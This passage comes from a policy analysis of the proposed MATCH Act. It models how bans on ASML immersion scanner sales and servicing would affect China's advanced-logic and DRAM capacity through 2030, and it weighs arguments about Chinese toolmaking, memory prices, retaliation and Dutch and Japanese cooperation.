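wafers per month = 1,850 × scanners in advanced logic × (1 − yearly loss)^years

Any ban takes effect at the start of 2027, which is sooner than the MATCH Act's deadlines would allow.

| Case | Scanners in advanced logic, end of 2030 | Yearly loss | Wafers per month, end of 2028 | Wafers per month, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 128 | none | 148,000 | 237,000 |
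| No new immersion scanners | 92 | none | 115,000 | 170,000 |
| No new scanners or servicing | 92 | 10% | 93,000 | 112,000 |

Under present rules, monthly capacity grows by about 44,000 wafers each year, within the range that Goldman Sachs expects for SMIC alone. A ban on new scanners lowers the 2030 total by 28 per cent. Banning new scanners and ending servicing lowers it by 53 per cent, and growth stops after 2030 because conversion no longer makes up for the decline. These figures are for a process with 40 immersion exposures per wafer. A 5nm-class process that needed 80 would halve capacity.

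The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | No new scanners, 2030 | No new scanners or servicing, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170,000 | 112,000 |
| 16 scanners in advanced logic at the start | 141,000 | 92,000 |
| No scanners in storage | 133,000 | 87,000 |
| No conversion | 96,000 | 63,000 |
| 20 conversions a year | 244,000 | 160,000 |
| 5% yearly loss | no change | 139,000 |
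| 30% yearly loss | no change | 41,000 |
| 50% yearly loss | no change | 11,000 |

While servicing continues, the number of scanners converted each year has the largest effect. Converting 20 a year instead of ten would more than make up for the loss of imports. Once servicing ends, the rate of decline matters most. Capacity still almost doubles by 2030 at a loss of 10 per cent a year, but falls by nearly a third at 30 per cent. If the scanners failed within a year, as some experts expect, almost no advanced capacity would be left in 2030.

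The effect of a sales ban also depends on what share of imported scanners would otherwise have gone to advanced logic. If that share were half instead of a fifth, capacity under present rules would reach 337,000 wafers a month by 2030, and a ban would cut that figure in half.

China could also respond to a loss of servicing by giving advanced chips first claim on every scanner that still worked. The time for which it could hold output steady is

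years = ln(scanners now ÷ scanners needed) ÷ −ln(1 − yearly loss)

With 300 immersion scanners today and 32 needed to make 59,000 advanced logic wafers a month, China could sustain that output for 21 years if it lost 10 per cent of its remaining scanners each year, 6 years at 30 per cent, or 3 years at 50 per cent. But as the number of scanners fell, it would have to cut production of other chips that need them, and eventually stop it entirely.

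That would not work for AI accelerators, which also need DRAM. On the higher of the earlier estimates, CXMT would need 94 scanners for its DRAM, and the three periods would shrink to about 8 years, 2.4 years and 15 months. Both calculations are probably too optimistic, because they assume that fabs could move any scanner to any line.

AI chips use only a small part of advanced logic capacity. If that capacity fell by 30 per cent a year, the 41,000 wafers a month left in 2030 would still be four to seven times what Huawei's accelerators needed in 2026. A shortage of memory could therefore limit AI chip production well before a shortage of logic wafers did.

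### The argument that a ban would cap capacity

Supporters of the MATCH Act believe that it would limit how many advanced chips China can make. Their argument depends on five claims:

1. Chinese fabs need foreign immersion scanners to make advanced chips.
2. China cannot build good enough replacements soon.
3. The scanners already in China cannot support much growth.
4. Those scanners will decline once foreign servicing stops.
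5. Allied governments will cooperate, or the United States can enforce the ban without them.

China's dependence on foreign scanners is well established. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) describes China's access to older lithography equipment as a greater threat than its EUV prototype. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says China produces only about 1 per cent of the lithography tools it needs. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably will not be able to for years.

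Mast's claim would be sound if China didn't already have scanners. In *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis for the research firm Capstone, Suri (2026) similarly expects that a well-enforced export ban would cripple China's ability to make leading-edge logic at scale. But the American Enterprise Institute, which also wants tighter controls, estimates that the 90 or so immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could alone support several million 7nm-class wafers. This is a theoretical maximum, apparently for a year, and a real line would make far fewer. Still, the existing stock leaves a lot of room for growth, especially if fabs convert mature lines.

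The case for a cap is therefore much stronger if the ban includes servicing. The American Enterprise Institute itself warns that with continued servicing, China's scanners could keep running indefinitely and undermine the other restrictions. Suri also expects limits on servicing to degrade the installed tools over time. The least certain part of the argument is how quickly that would happen.

#### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

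ASML has called restrictions on its DUV sales counterproductive, and CSIS and Lin Qingyuan of Bernstein expect them to speed up the development of Chinese tools. Consistent with this, Chinese fabs avoided domestic scanners while they could buy ASML's.

But China was trying to replace foreign scanners long before it lost access to any. The technical roadmap for its Made in China 2025 industrial plan called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's study of allied export controls. China missed the target for immersion scanners. A ban would leave Chinese toolmakers' goal unchanged but make customers more willing to buy from them.

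*Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues the opposite, that continued foreign servicing helps China develop its own scanners. This is plausible, because a fab can test a new scanner properly only if the rest of its line is working. Chiu also thinks existing American rules offer a way to respond, in which case the government would not have to wait for Congress.

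#### Memory prices and retaliation

CSIS warns that cutting off CXMT and YMTC, which both rely heavily on ASML, would worsen the global memory shortage. Memory prices had already risen by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to ship 12 per cent of the world's DRAM bits in 2027, so a large drop in its output would affect buyers everywhere. A sales ban alone would mostly slow CXMT's expansion, but a loss of servicing could reduce its current output.

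This objection assumes that a ban would seriously damage Chinese fabs, so it conflicts with the argument that China could easily cope. Both could be true if China protected advanced logic production by taking scanners and parts from memory fabs, but it would then have less DRAM for its own AI chips.

China could also retaliate. Its commerce ministry warned that the American bills would "severely disrupt" semiconductor supply chains, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of older chips, China's response disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to shut factories in Mexico, CSIS reports.

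#### Would the allies go along?

The United States has leverage over ASML because ASML's scanners use light sources that Cymer makes in California. Suri thinks ASML would find it extremely hard to design American technology out of its machines. But Suri estimates that the MATCH Act would put up to $8 billion of the company's revenue at risk, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion in sales.

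CSIS argues that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls on their own beyond those in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on goods with military uses. This claim seems too strong, since both introduced their own licensing rules for chipmaking tools in 2023. CSIS's argument that new controls would need slow and difficult legislative work is more persuasive.

American pressure on allies has failed before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk, which recounts the episode, thinks the MATCH Act is less likely to cause a similar rift with allies, because negotiations have gone on for years and the Dutch and Japanese already accept some American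 jurisdiction over chip tools. It still expects the Trump administration to enforce no more than the minimum.

The Dutch government still opposes the MATCH Act. On 27 November, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).
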